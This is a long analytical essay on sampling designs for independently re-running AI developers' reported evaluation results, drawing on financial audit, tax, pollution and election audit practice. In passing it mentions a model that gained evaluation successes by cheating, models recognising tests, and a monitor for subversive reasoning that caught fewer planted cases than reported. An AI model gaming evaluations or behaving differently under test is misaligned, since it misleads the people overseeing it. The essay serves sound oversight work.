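Targeted checks can understate a developer's error rate as well as exaggerate it. A developer may take most care over the results that decide its safeguards, because it expects people to examine them. Those results may all hold even if many of the others are wrong. Unless the checker re-runs some of the others, it doesn't know whether its targeted sample makes the developer look better or worse than it is.

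If the sample is random, the checker can use the errors in it to estimate the errors in the whole list. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives the example of an auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the items, the auditor can project overstatements of $60,000 for all of them. Similarly, if two of eight randomly drawn results were wrong, the checker's best estimate would be that a quarter of the whole list was wrong.

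That estimate of the error rate would be unbiased but very rough. A quarter of the 36 results on the list is nine, but a 95% confidence interval would run from two to 22 results.

### What three or eight random re-runs can find

In this example, the checker has already chosen four of the 40 results for targeted re-runs, which leaves 36 to sample from. Financial auditors also leave out of their samples any items they have already decided to examine. Suppose that four of the 36 are wrong, and the checker doesn't know this.

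In general, let N be the number of results on the list, d the number that are wrong and n the number the checker draws. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n results from N, and all are equally likely. Of these, C(N − d, n) contain only correct results, so dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every error. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − C(N − d, n)/C(N, n)

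With three draws, 4,960 of the 7,140 possible selections (69%) contain none of the four wrong results, so the checker would find at least one 31% of the time. With eight draws, it would find at least one 65% of the time.

| Random re-runs out of 36 | Chance of finding an error if 1 is wrong | If 4 are wrong | If 10 are wrong | Wrong results still possible if every re-run holds (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
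| 3 | 8% | 31% | 64% | up to 22 |
| 8 | 22% | 65% | 95% | up to 10 |
| 12 | 33% | 82% | 99% | up to 6 |
| 19 | 53% | 96% | over 99% | up to 3 |

The last column shows what the checker can conclude if all the re-runs hold. If 11 of the 36 results were wrong, eight random re-runs would all hold only 3.6% of the time, so the checker can rule out 11 at 95% confidence. If ten were wrong, the re-runs would all hold 5.2% of the time, just above the 5% cutoff, so the checker can't rule out ten wrong results, more than a quarter of the list. Eight clean re-runs don't make ten errors likely, but if a developer announced that "all eight random checks passed", many readers would take this as much stronger evidence than it is.

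These figures also assume that re-running a wrong result always exposes the error. If a re-run exposed it only 80% of the time, eight draws would have a 56% chance of exposing at least one of the four errors, instead of 65%. The calculation leaves out problems that a re-run would repeat, such as weak elicitation or a badly chosen test.

Re-running three of the 36 results at random works quite well for keeping every result open to checking. Each result has a one in 12 chance of selection, so the developer has to keep the model version, prompts and logs for all of them. But any particular false result still has a 92% chance of not being selected.

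A small random sample is more likely to catch an unforeseen error if the error affects many results. If one fault in the developer's software has spoiled ten results, three random draws have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. They will probably miss a typing mistake that has spoiled only one result. Finding one wrong result can also lead to others. The PCAOB tells auditors who find more misstatements than they expected to reassess the risks and consider changing their other tests. Likewise, a checker whose random re-run fails should find out why, then look at other results that might have the same fault.

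A small random share is least useful for estimating how common errors are, but a checker can combine samples from several system cards. Suppose it draws eight of 36 results from each of a developer's five latest cards, and all 40 hold up when re-run. It can then be 95% confident that at most 11 of the 180 results, or about 6%, are wrong. After one card, that upper limit would be 28%. The combined figure describes the five cards together, though, and is a less reliable guide to the newest one if the developer has changed its practices.

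The precision of such an estimate depends much more on the number of re-runs than on the percentage of the list they cover. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of the evaluations that organisations submit to a shared pool. Every organisation would have at least one submission re-run per cycle, and the remaining re-runs would favour submissions with scores near certain safety limits.

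Even with a plain random draw, a 2% sample would be less likely to find an error in a small pool than in a large one. If a tenth of the submissions were wrong, drawing ten out of 500 would find at least one of them about 65% of the time, but drawing two out of 100 would do so only 19% of the time. For one system card with 40 results, 2% is less than one re-run. A checker should therefore decide what it wants to be able to detect or rule out, then calculate how many results to re-run.

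### What to announce and what to keep secret

A checker that wants to influence a developer's behaviour has to decide how much to reveal in advance about which results it will re-run. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses a similar choice by comparing school tests with speed checks.

Suppose ten police cars can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $100. If drivers don't know where the police are, speeding carries a 10% chance of a fine on each mile, or an average of $10 a mile. A driver who values speeding at $5 a mile will obey the limit everywhere. If the police announced their positions, that driver would speed on the 90 unwatched miles.

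Another driver, who is late for work, values speeding at $20 a mile. An average cost of $10 won't deter that driver anywhere, so keeping the police positions secret achieves nothing. If the police announce them, the driver will at least slow down on the ten miles they watch. Secrecy works when a small incentive spread over the whole road is enough to persuade people, but otherwise it is better to concentrate the incentive in a few known places.

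For schools, Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what a test will cover, because otherwise they may give up on all of the material. Students who learn more easily can know less about what the test will cover, which gives them a reason to study the whole subject. Predictable tests seem to affect what schools teach. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that students did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger part of earlier state tests.

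For AI evaluations, the argument supports publishing the selection rule but keeping the random picks secret. For example, the checker might commit to re-running every deciding result and eight of the others, chosen at random. A developer has the most to gain from a favourable error in a deciding result, so a small chance of a re-run may not be enough to make it careful, and the checker should announce that a re-run is certain. The developer gains little from an error in most other results, so a 22% chance of a re-run may be enough to make it careful with all of them, but only if it doesn't know which eight the checker will pick. Deterrence also depends on the penalties a developer faces when a result turns out to be wrong.

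A developer could exploit a published rule, and Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against such gaming. For example, a developer might rewrite its argument so that the conclusion no longer seems to depend on an awkward result. But that result would then go into the random pool, where the checker could still draw it. Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, but outsiders could then no longer tell whether the checker had followed it or had avoided results that might embarrass a client.

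### A draw that both sides can verify

The random draw has to come after the developer has finalized its results. If the developer knew the selection while it was still testing, it could take special care over the chosen tests. If it could still change its list of results after the draw, it could correct or remove any it expected to fail the re-run. PCAOB inspectors avoid both problems by selecting from completed audits, and firms can't influence the choice, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*.

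The developer may suspect the checker too. A checker that drew numbers in private could keep drawing until it got a selection it liked, whether because it wanted cheap re-runs or because it hoped to find a scandal. The two sides can remove that suspicion with a simple procedure:

1. The developer numbers the results and writes them in a file with their scores, model versions and test set-ups. It publishes the file's hash, a short code that a standard program computes from the contents. If anyone later alters a single digit in the file, the program will produce a different hash.
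2. Both sides publish the number of re-runs and name a future event that neither can control, such as a national lottery draw the following Saturday.
3. After the lottery, the checker combines the winning numbers with the number of each result on the list and computes a hash for each combination. It re-runs the eight results with the lowest hashes.

Anyone with the list can repeat the last step and get the same eight results. Because the hashes behave like random numbers, each result has practically the same chance of selection, and nobody can know the selection before the lottery.

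With a public lottery, neither side learns the outcome before the other. The two sides could instead each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and then reveal and combine them, but whoever revealed second would already know the outcome and could refuse to continue if they disliked it.

The procedure does not show that the list was complete. The PCAOB's sampling standard warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a checker can't draw a test that the developer left off the list.

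Both sides also need to agree on what happens if the draw picks a result that the checker can't repeat, such as a laboratory trial that would take months. Replacing it with an easier one would exempt results that are hard to repeat from checking. The PCAOB tells auditors who can't examine a selected item to ask whether their conclusion would change if it were wrong. If seven of the eight selected results hold up and the checker counts the eighth, which it couldn't repeat, as wrong, the number of wrong results it can't rule out rises from ten to 15.

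## Does targeted checking find more errors than random checking?

Tax, pollution, workplace safety and audit inspectors also have to split a small number of checks between suspicious cases and random ones. Targeted checks do better in most available comparisons. How much better depends on how well anyone can predict where the problems are, and on what the inspectors want from a check.

### More errors or larger ones

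The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, runs both random and targeted audits. It draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random from groups based on income and claimed tax credits, and auditors check each one almost line by line. Its targeted audits cover only specific issues in returns that a statistical model rates as likely to need a large correction. Because the targeted audits are less thorough, comparing the two sets of findings directly would understate how well targeting finds errors.

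Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, avoided this problem by using only the random audits. The IRS had already audited every return in this set, so the researchers, some of whom worked there, could calculate what any selection method would have found. For each year from 2006 to 2014, they had a program choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It chose at random for the first two years, then used the results of its earlier audits to predict how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. They repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the returns.

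| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias in the estimate of average underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% |
| As above, with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% |

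Auditing the tax returns with the highest predictions found 3.4 times as much unpaid tax as auditing returns at random, mainly because the errors it found were about two and a half times as large on average. The number of errors rose much less. About 380 of 600 targeted audits found at least $200, compared with about 280 of 600 random audits.

A checker of AI results can make a similar gain without knowing anything about where the errors are. Suppose each of the 40 results in a system card has a 10% chance of being wrong, and six of them are deciding results, where an error could change a safeguard. Re-running those six would find 0.6 errors on average, the same as re-running six results chosen at random. But only 15% of the errors found at random would be in deciding results, so the targeted re-runs would find nearly seven times as many errors that could change a safeguard.

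Now suppose the developer takes more care over its deciding results, so that only 5% of them are wrong. The six targeted re-runs would find 0.3 errors on average, about half as many as six random re-runs, but they would still find nearly seven times as many important errors. Anyone who judged the checker by the total number of errors found would conclude that the targeting had failed.

### What the audit inspections show

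The PCAOB's inspections let us compare error rates in audits chosen by risk and at random. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of three large firms, Deloitte, KPMG and Ernst & Young. At each firm it chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" that examines current risks and emerging topics chose the other four. The PCAOB classes an audit as seriously deficient if its inspectors believe the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts or financial controls.

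The table combines counts from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). "Other audits" are those chosen at random or by the target team.

| Inspection year | Firms | Risk-based audits with serious deficiencies | Other audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All three | 39 of 128 (30%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
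| 2024 | KPMG and Ernst & Young | 29 of 96 (30%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |
| 2025 | All three | 14 of 144 (10%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |

In 2024 and 2025, the PCAOB clearly found deficient audits more often when it chose audits based on risk. All 14 deficient audits in 2025 were in the risk-based group, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if the selection method made no difference. Deloitte's 2024 results fit the same pattern, with no serious deficiencies among its 15 audits that were not chosen for risk.

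The 2023 gap is small enough to be chance. At Deloitte, nine of the 42 risk-based audits and three of the 14 others were deficient, which is 21% of each. The PCAOB also counts the random audits together with the target team's. Ten audits in that combined group were deficient in 2023, so the rate among the 30 random audits could be anywhere from zero, if the target team chose all ten, to a third, if it chose none. A third is slightly more than the risk-based rate.

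A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Of the 18 Ernst & Young audits with serious deficiencies in 2024, only one led a company to restate its accounts in connection with the inspection. An AI developer could similarly report a correct score from a badly documented test. PCAOB inspectors also review only part of each audit, usually the more complex or risky areas, even when they chose the audit at random. The results for the random group therefore come from targeted checks within randomly chosen audits, and inspectors could miss errors in routine, lower-risk areas in both groups.

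The 2025 figures need particular caution. Across the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the odds that chance explains the last drop at one in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator became more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%.

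If the PCAOB did drop borderline findings, that might help explain why no random audit was deficient in 2025. It wouldn't explain the gap in 2024, because the PCAOB published those results in March 2025, almost a year before its new chair took office.

### Whether a check changes behaviour

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat that measured both whether problems were found and whether they were fixed. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they worked with the state's Pollution Control Board and 960 industrial plants, including the 473 in their experiment on auditors' pay.

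The Board normally chose which plants to inspect. The researchers selected half of the plants at random for additional inspections, which the Board's staff carried out but could not direct to the plants they suspected. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each selected plant was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The selected plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others.

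Doubling the number of inspections had little effect on compliance. In *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that about 60% of final readings at comparison plants were within the legal limits. They estimate that the extra inspections raised this share by about 2.5 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty includes zero. The random inspections also found fewer extreme violators than the Board's own inspections did.

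The Board inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues modeled how the Board chose plants and how the plants responded. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This result depends on the model being right, since no group of plants in the experiment had its targeted inspections replaced by random ones.

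The Board achieved this even though, according to the researchers, it had poor information about pollution. A rough idea of which plants are worst can be enough if a few are far dirtier than the rest. The Board could also keep returning to a plant. In one case it inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but two further inspections led to a second closure order in May. The Board withdrew that order in June, after the plant changed its production process. Random selection would be unlikely to send inspectors back to one plant so often.

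The supplement divides the Board's dealings with each plant into rounds. Officials left the plant alone in about 83% of the rounds with comparison plants. That may be another reason random inspections achieved so little, since a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an inspection than one with extreme readings.

If a checker finds that a score that affects no decision is three points too high, and nothing happens, more re-runs of that kind probably won't make an AI developer more careful. If the checker finds an error in a result that determines which safeguards a model needs, the developer's own safety framework may require new ones. Targeted checks can therefore give the developer more reason to be careful, but only if it follows its framework after learning of the error.

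In the Gujarat experiment, the officials who decided whether to act against a plant did not know if the inspection report came from a plant with additional random inspections. Whoever judges whether a reported result has held up should likewise not know why it was selected. Someone who knows that a result was picked because it looked suspicious may investigate a three-point difference that they would dismiss in a randomly picked result.

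### Random checks that teach inspectors where to look

Inspectors have to learn which cases deserve attention before they can target well, and random checks are a good way to learn this. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

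*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect of workplace inspections using an OSHA programme that allocated some of them at random. The workplaces that weren't drawn show what would have happened without an inspection. Comparing workplaces OSHA chose to inspect with those it didn't might have shown more injuries at the inspected ones simply because OSHA chose dangerous places. An average inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction, which implies that about 27 would otherwise have occurred.

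The researchers then used machine learning to make two predictions for each workplace: how many serious injuries it would have, and how many of those an inspection would prevent. The two can differ. A warehouse might have many injuries from heavy lifting, which an inspector can do little about, while a factory with fewer injuries might have an unguarded machine that an inspector would get fixed. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

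The simpler rule is to re-run the results most likely to be wrong. This could work much worse in AI than in OSHA's case. A result may be very likely to be wrong because of weak elicitation, which a re-run would only repeat. It would be better to re-run a result that is less likely to be wrong, as long as a re-run could reveal the error.

OSHA didn't use either rule, so the gains are estimates of what it could have achieved. The workplaces in the random draw may also differ from others, and Johnson and colleagues discuss in their online appendix whether the findings apply to other workplaces.

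A poor measure of risk can also undo the advantage of targeting. A researcher argues in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules. This method also misses firms whose rates look low because they report injuries inaccurately or because their dangerous conditions haven't hurt anyone yet. This doesn't contradict Johnson and colleagues, who predicted future injuries from many workplace characteristics and counted injuries prevented rather than rules broken.

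The second kind of mistake is especially relevant to AI, because the scores a checker uses to rank results come from the developer. Re-running a few results chosen at random could reveal errors that the checker's ranking misses.

The IRS does random audits on a much larger scale, and uses only their results to train the main risk model that helps select returns for targeted audits. But in simulations by Henderson and colleagues, including results from targeted audits improved the predictions. A checker with very few re-runs should learn from all of them, both targeted and random.

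Their simulations also tested a rule that favoured returns with uncertain predictions, because such a return might conceal a large underpayment and auditing it was expected to give the program more information. The rule led to more audits of high earners, whose underpayments were harder to predict, but found no more unpaid tax than choosing the highest predictions. A checker may similarly want to re-run the tests it understands least. If a test's scores are erratic for reasons nobody can identify, the checker may learn very little from re-running it.

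### The cost of measuring

Targeted checks are weakest for estimating how common errors are. In the tax simulations, one program always audited the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It estimated the average underpayment by predicting it for every return, audited or not. After the first two years it learned mostly from suspicious returns, so its estimate was off by about 16% on average.

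Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced that bias to about 6%. The program found 5% less unpaid tax, a difference within the margin of error. The loss was small partly because even the best predictions were often wrong, and more than a third of the targeted audits had found almost nothing.

Henderson and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, removes the bias in principle. It sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, then draws at random, with higher odds for returns in riskier groups. To estimate the average, it gives more weight to audited returns that were less likely to be selected. The best-performing version found $41.5 million and had a bias of only 0.4%.

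However, an unbiased method can still give a poor estimate in any one run. The estimates from this version had a standard deviation of 31% of the true value, compared with about 15% for random selection. Another version reduced this to about 25% but found $1 million less. A checker with eight re-runs would get a much less precise estimate than this program, which made 600 choices a year.

For tax, a good estimate of total underpayment is worth having. The IRS put the total at $441 billion in the figure that Henderson and colleagues cite, and US agencies are legally required to produce such estimates. A checker with one system card may care much more about whether the card's six deciding results are right than about the error rate for all 40. An auditor who examines the same developer every year has more reason to measure the rate, because a rise would show that the developer's testing was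 getting worse.

### How far this applies to AI

The inspectors in these studies had far more cases to learn from than a checker of AI results does. A checker may have 40 results, no earlier re-runs of the developer's evaluations, and an AI model that will be out of date within months. The checker can't train a useful statistical model on that, so its predictions will depend mostly on judgement.

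Judgement can still work, as it did for the Gujarat regulators despite their poor information. But they could revisit the same plants, while a checker of AI results will often face a new model. A developer's test software, scoring methods and staff are likely to change more slowly than its models, so a checker should record which software produced each faulty result and how the error arose. If two of last year's errors came from a program that scores hacking tests, this year's results from the same program are good candidates for a re-run, even though the model is new.

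Past experience becomes less useful when conditions change suddenly. One reason the PCAOB raised the share of its checks chosen at random in 2021 was that "the effects of COVID-19 were unpredictable" (quoted in Jim Hamilton Blog, 2022). A checker of AI evaluations could also raise its random share when a developer replaces its test software or releases a model with very different abilities. It need not change its rule for the results that the developer's argument depends on, since it finds those by reading the argument rather than by studying past errors.

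AI also has no well-known equivalent of the PCAOB's counts, which would show why a checker chose each re-run and whether the reported result held up. OpenAI's published account of its external testing describes no strict re-runs, so it can't provide such counts. The Chicago classroom retests are closer to AI evaluation re-runs than tax or pollution checks are, because they repeated tests and included a random group. However, the signs of a false AI score may be quite different from the signs of a false classroom score.

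One checker would need a long time to fill this gap alone. Suppose 30% of targeted results and 10% of random ones are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a checker would need about 60 re-runs of each kind, or 15 system cards with four targeted and four random re-runs per card. Several checkers could do that many re-runs within a year or so by pooling their records, provided they agreed on what counts as an error and recorded the reason for each selection before the re-run began.

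## How can the criteria be combined into one sample?

A checker can use the same set of re-runs to look for serious errors and to measure how common errors are. To do both, it has to fix each result's chance of being picked before the draw, which statisticians call the inclusion probability, and then use those probabilities to interpret what it finds. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every reported result, with its model version, test set-up and likely cost to repeat.
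2. Re-run all the deciding results.
3. Give each of the remaining results a risk score.
4. Pick some of them by risk-weighted sampling, a random draw in which a higher score means a higher chance.
5. Pick a few more with equal chances.
6. If errors appear, extend the sample by rules agreed beforehand.

In step 3, a result's score goes up if it is just below a threshold, and also if it looks anomalous, because each makes it more likely that something is wrong. Neither guarantees a re-run.

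### Key items and monetary units

Financial auditors also examine some items in full and sample the rest. The PCAOB uses "key items" for those that auditors single out because they are important or look risky. Under its sampling standard, auditors should examine every item for which the risk of relying on a sample isn't justified, such as one that could by itself contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement.

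Auditors then have to estimate the errors in each group separately and add the results. If the errors in the key items come to $2,000 and the sample of the other items projects to $60,000 in errors, the estimate for the whole account is $62,000. Auditors don't scale up the $2,000, because the key items don't represent the other items.

For the sampled part, auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which selects individual units of money rather than accounts. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the audit sampling standard of Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes the method. Suppose customers owe a company £1 million. The auditor picks 50 of those pounds, spaced £20,000 apart from a random start, and examines each account containing one in full. An account of £5,000 has a one in four chance of being picked, and any account of £20,000 or more is certain to be. The FRC notes that this directs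 effort towards the larger items and can make the sample smaller.

Monetary unit sampling is much weaker at finding items recorded too low. If the company enters a £20,000 debt as £200, the debt has only a 1% chance of being picked. Weighting test results by risk has the same weakness, because the draw will rarely pick a bad result that the checker has scored as harmless. The equal-chance picks in step 5 partly make up for this.

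### Weighting by how far an error could change the outcome

Test results have no value in pounds, so a checker needs another measure of size. Some election audits measure size by how much an error in one place could change the outcome, which suits test results better.

In these audits, officials count the paper ballots from some precincts (voting districts) by hand and compare them with the machine totals. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest calculate the largest error each precinct could contain. They assume that nobody could switch more than 20% of a precinct's votes without arousing suspicion. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so a precinct of 1,000 votes could change the margin by up to 400. Officials then select precincts at random, with each precinct's chance of selection proportional to its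 largest possible error.

Aslam and colleagues tried this on data from a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, with 640 precincts of between 132 and 1,637 votes. They assumed a winning margin of 1%, which errors in the seven largest precincts could have reversed. If every precinct had an equal chance of being chosen, officials would have to count 193 precincts, with about 95,000 votes, to have a 92% chance of including a precinct with errors if the outcome was wrong. With weighted chances, about 92 precincts and 50,000 votes would be enough. Weighting also makes cheating harder, because someone who avoids the large precincts must tamper with many small ones, and each one increases the chance of being caught.

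The saving depends on the 20% limit. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) calls that limit "neither reasonable nor defensible" and cites Humboldt County, where a voting system had silently dropped an entire batch of 197 ballots. A checker who assumed that no AI score could be wrong by more than ten points would run the same risk of missing a larger error. For example, GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell by about half once reviewers discounted the successes it had gained by cheating.

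Giving results unequal chances of selection can also look unfair. In *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008), the statistician Philip Stark notes that unequal chances would bring election audits much closer to financial ones, but might raise legal objections because some ballots would be more likely to be checked than others. AI developers have weaker grounds to object than voters, but a checker should still publish how it sets its weights, so that a company whose results it re-runs often can see why.

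### Scoring the remaining results

Researchers who repeat published studies also have to choose among them, because they can't repeat them all. In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2023) propose ranking studies by "replication value", which depends on how important a study is and how uncertain its findings are. Both matter, because researchers learn little from repeating a study whose findings are already secure or one that nobody relies on.

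Importance and uncertainty are both hard to measure. According to FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a chapter in a guide to replication, Isager and colleagues suggest using citation counts to estimate importance and sample size to estimate uncertainty. FORRT warns that researchers sometimes cite a study as a bad example, so a citation doesn't always mean that they rely on it. Counting how often a system card mentions each result could mislead a checker in the same way. Asking what would change if a result were wrong is a safer way to judge its importance.

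A checker also has to consider cost. One simple risk score is:

risk score = (chance of error × harm of a wrong conclusion) / cost of a re-run

The chance of error should include only errors that a re-run could reveal. The checker raises the estimate if the score is just below a threshold or far from its predicted value, if the test method has changed, or if the same software has produced errors before. The checker can rate harm from 1 to 10, where 10 means that people would face serious danger if everyone believed the wrong result, and can count the work of a re-run in staff days.

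The table scores five results from an invented system card. The last column shows the score without dividing by cost.

| Result | Chance of error | Harm | Cost (days) | Risk score | Score without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model recognises tests | 15% | 5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Attack on a simulated network | 20% | 6 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Chemistry quiz | 5% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
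| Laboratory trial with novices | 30% | 5 | 50 | 0.03 | 1.50 |
| Simple hacking test | 5% | 1 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

All these inputs are guesses, so the checker should vary them and see how the order changes. Because the score is a product, doubling the chance of error has the same effect as doubling the harm or halving the cost. If one guess for each result could be off by a factor of two, any of the top three could come first. For instance, the quiz could score 0.40 while the test-recognition result scored 0.19. But none of the three would fall below the laboratory trial or the simple hacking test. If two guesses about the same result were each off by that much and pushed its score in the same direction, the quiz could drop to 0.05 and the trial could rise to 0.12, putting the trial above the quiz.

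The harm scale matters less in this example. Squaring the points, so that serious harm counts for much more, leaves the five results in the same order.

Leaving out cost has a much larger effect, moving the laboratory trial from fourth to first. Whether to leave it out depends on the checker's budget. If the checker has a fixed number of staff days, the score should include cost, because one trial would take as many days as 25 two-day tests. If a sponsor will pay for 12 re-runs whatever they cost, there is no reason to penalise the expensive ones. A low score caused by cost doesn't make the trial unimportant, and the checker can still review its records without repeating it.

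Dividing by the time each re-run takes can also favour trivial tests. If the checker gives all five results the same 10% chance of error, the chemistry quiz comes first only because it takes half a day. When a system card contains many such quizzes and one script can run them all, the checker may do better to re-run every quiz and sample only from the other results. Similarly, one of the PCAOB's examples of when to examine every item is when auditors can automate the procedure.

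The checker has to decide how far to trust its guesses about the chance of error. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) study this problem for auditors who have an AI system that predicts which transactions are wrong. Ideally, each transaction's chance of being drawn would be proportional to its value times the share of that value that is misstated. The auditor doesn't know that share, but can use the AI system's prediction of it if that prediction is reliably close to the truth. In the paper's simulations, using predictions within 10% of the true share reduced the number of transactions the auditor had to examine.

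They recommend selecting transactions by value alone if the auditor doesn't know how accurate the predictions are, then using the predictions to make the estimate more precise. Their method measures how well the predictions match the audited transactions and gives the predictions little weight if the match is poor.

For a checker of AI results, harm is the closest equivalent to a transaction's value, because the checker can judge it by reading the developer's argument. The chance of error corresponds to the prediction. A checker that has never re-run a developer's results has no evidence that its predictions are accurate, so it could give every result the same chance of error and use only harm and cost to set the odds of picking each one. After two or three system cards, it can compare its predictions with what the re-runs found and start using them if they were accurate.

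### Forty results and 12 re-runs

The invented system card has 40 results, and the checker can do up to 12 re-runs. Four of the results are deciding: the 54% biology score, a test of the filters on biology questions, a test of writing code to exploit a weakness, and the 95% detection rate of the monitor for subversive reasoning. The checker re-runs all four, which leaves 36 results and up to eight re-runs.

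It scores the 36 results and divides each score by their average, 0.125, to get a weight. The test-recognition result has a weight of 3, and the simple hacking test has a weight of 0.2.

Five re-runs go to a weighted draw that works like monetary unit sampling. The checker lays the 36 results end to end along a line, each as long as its weight, so that the line is 36 units long. It marks five points 7.2 units apart, starting at a random point in the first 7.2 units, and picks every result that contains a mark. The order on the line has to be settled beforehand, and a public lottery can supply the starting point. A result with a weight of 3 has a 3/7.2 chance of being picked, or about 42%, and one with a weight of 0.2 has a chance of about 3%. (If any result had a weight of 7.2 or more, it would be certain to contain a mark, and the checker should move it to the group that it re-runs in full.)

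The other three re-runs go to a separate draw in which each of the 36 results has a chance of 3/36, or about 8%. The two draws are independent, so the chance that a result escapes both is the product of its chances of escaping each. If a is its chance in the weighted draw and b its chance in the equal-chance draw, its inclusion probability is:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

For the test-recognition result, this is 1 − 0.583 × 0.917, or about 0.47. For the simple hacking test, it is 1 − 0.972 × 0.917, or about 0.11.

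If both draws pick the same result, the checker re-runs it only once. This will happen about 0.4 times per system card, so the checker will do 11.6 re-runs on average. The checker should not replace the duplicate with another result, because that would change the inclusion probabilities, but it can save the spare re-run in case it has to extend the sample.

The formula has to match how the checker draws. Aslam and colleagues put each precinct back before the next draw, so the same precinct can be drawn more than once. If the checker did this in its five weighted draws, the inclusion probability of the test-recognition result would be 0.41 instead of 0.47.

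A weighted draw also makes mistakes in the scores less damaging than they would be if the checker took the five highest. If the checker's estimate of the chance of error in the test-recognition result had been half as large, that result might have dropped out of the top five and would then have had no chance of being re-run based on its score. In the weighted draw, the same change lowers its chance of selection from 47% to about 28%.

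The checker could divide the eight re-runs differently:

| Weighted picks | Equal-chance picks | Chance for a result with weight 3 | Chance for a result with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 67% | 4% |
| 5 | 3 | 47% | 11% |
| 3 | 5 | 35% | 15% |
| 0 | 8 | 22% | 22% |

Moving three picks from the weighted draw to the equal-chance draw cuts the high-scoring result's chance of selection by less than a third and more than doubles the low-scoring result's chance. A checker needs more equal-chance picks when its scores are guesses than when they are well tested.

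### From three errors to an estimate

Three of the re-runs give different results from the developer's. The monitor catches 60 of the 100 planted examples, while the developer reported 95. The model recognises tests much more often than the developer reported. The simple hacking test, which the developer scored at 12%, comes out far higher because the scoring program had marked correct answers as wrong.

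Three errors in 12 re-runs is a quarter, which would suggest ten wrong results out of 40. But the 12 are not typical of the 40, since the checker deliberately chose more of the risky ones. To correct for this, it divides each error by the inclusion probability of the result. The monitor test was certain to be picked, so it counts as 1/1, or one wrong result. The test-recognition error counts as 1/0.465, or about 2.1. The hacking test counts as 1/0.109, or about 9.2. The estimate is the sum:

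1 + 2.1 + 9.2 ≈ 12 wrong results out of 40

Dividing each error by its chance of being drawn makes up for the errors that the draw misses. If the checker repeated the draw many times, the hacking test would come up in about one draw in nine. Its error would add nothing to the estimate in the other eight, so it has to count about ninefold when the checker does find it. Averaged over all the draws, it then counts once. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and Henderson and colleagues used it to estimate unpaid tax.

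The correction can also lower an estimate. If the second and third errors had both occurred in results with a weight of 3, the estimated total would have been 1 + 2.1 + 2.1, or about five, although three of the 12 re-runs would still have failed.

An estimate that is right on average can be far off in any single draw. Suppose these three results are the only wrong ones on the list. The table shows what the checker could find, treating the two sampled errors as picked independently.

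| Errors found besides the monitor test | How often | Estimated wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48% | 1.0 |
| Test recognition only | 41% | 3.1 |
| Hacking test only | 6% | 10.2 |
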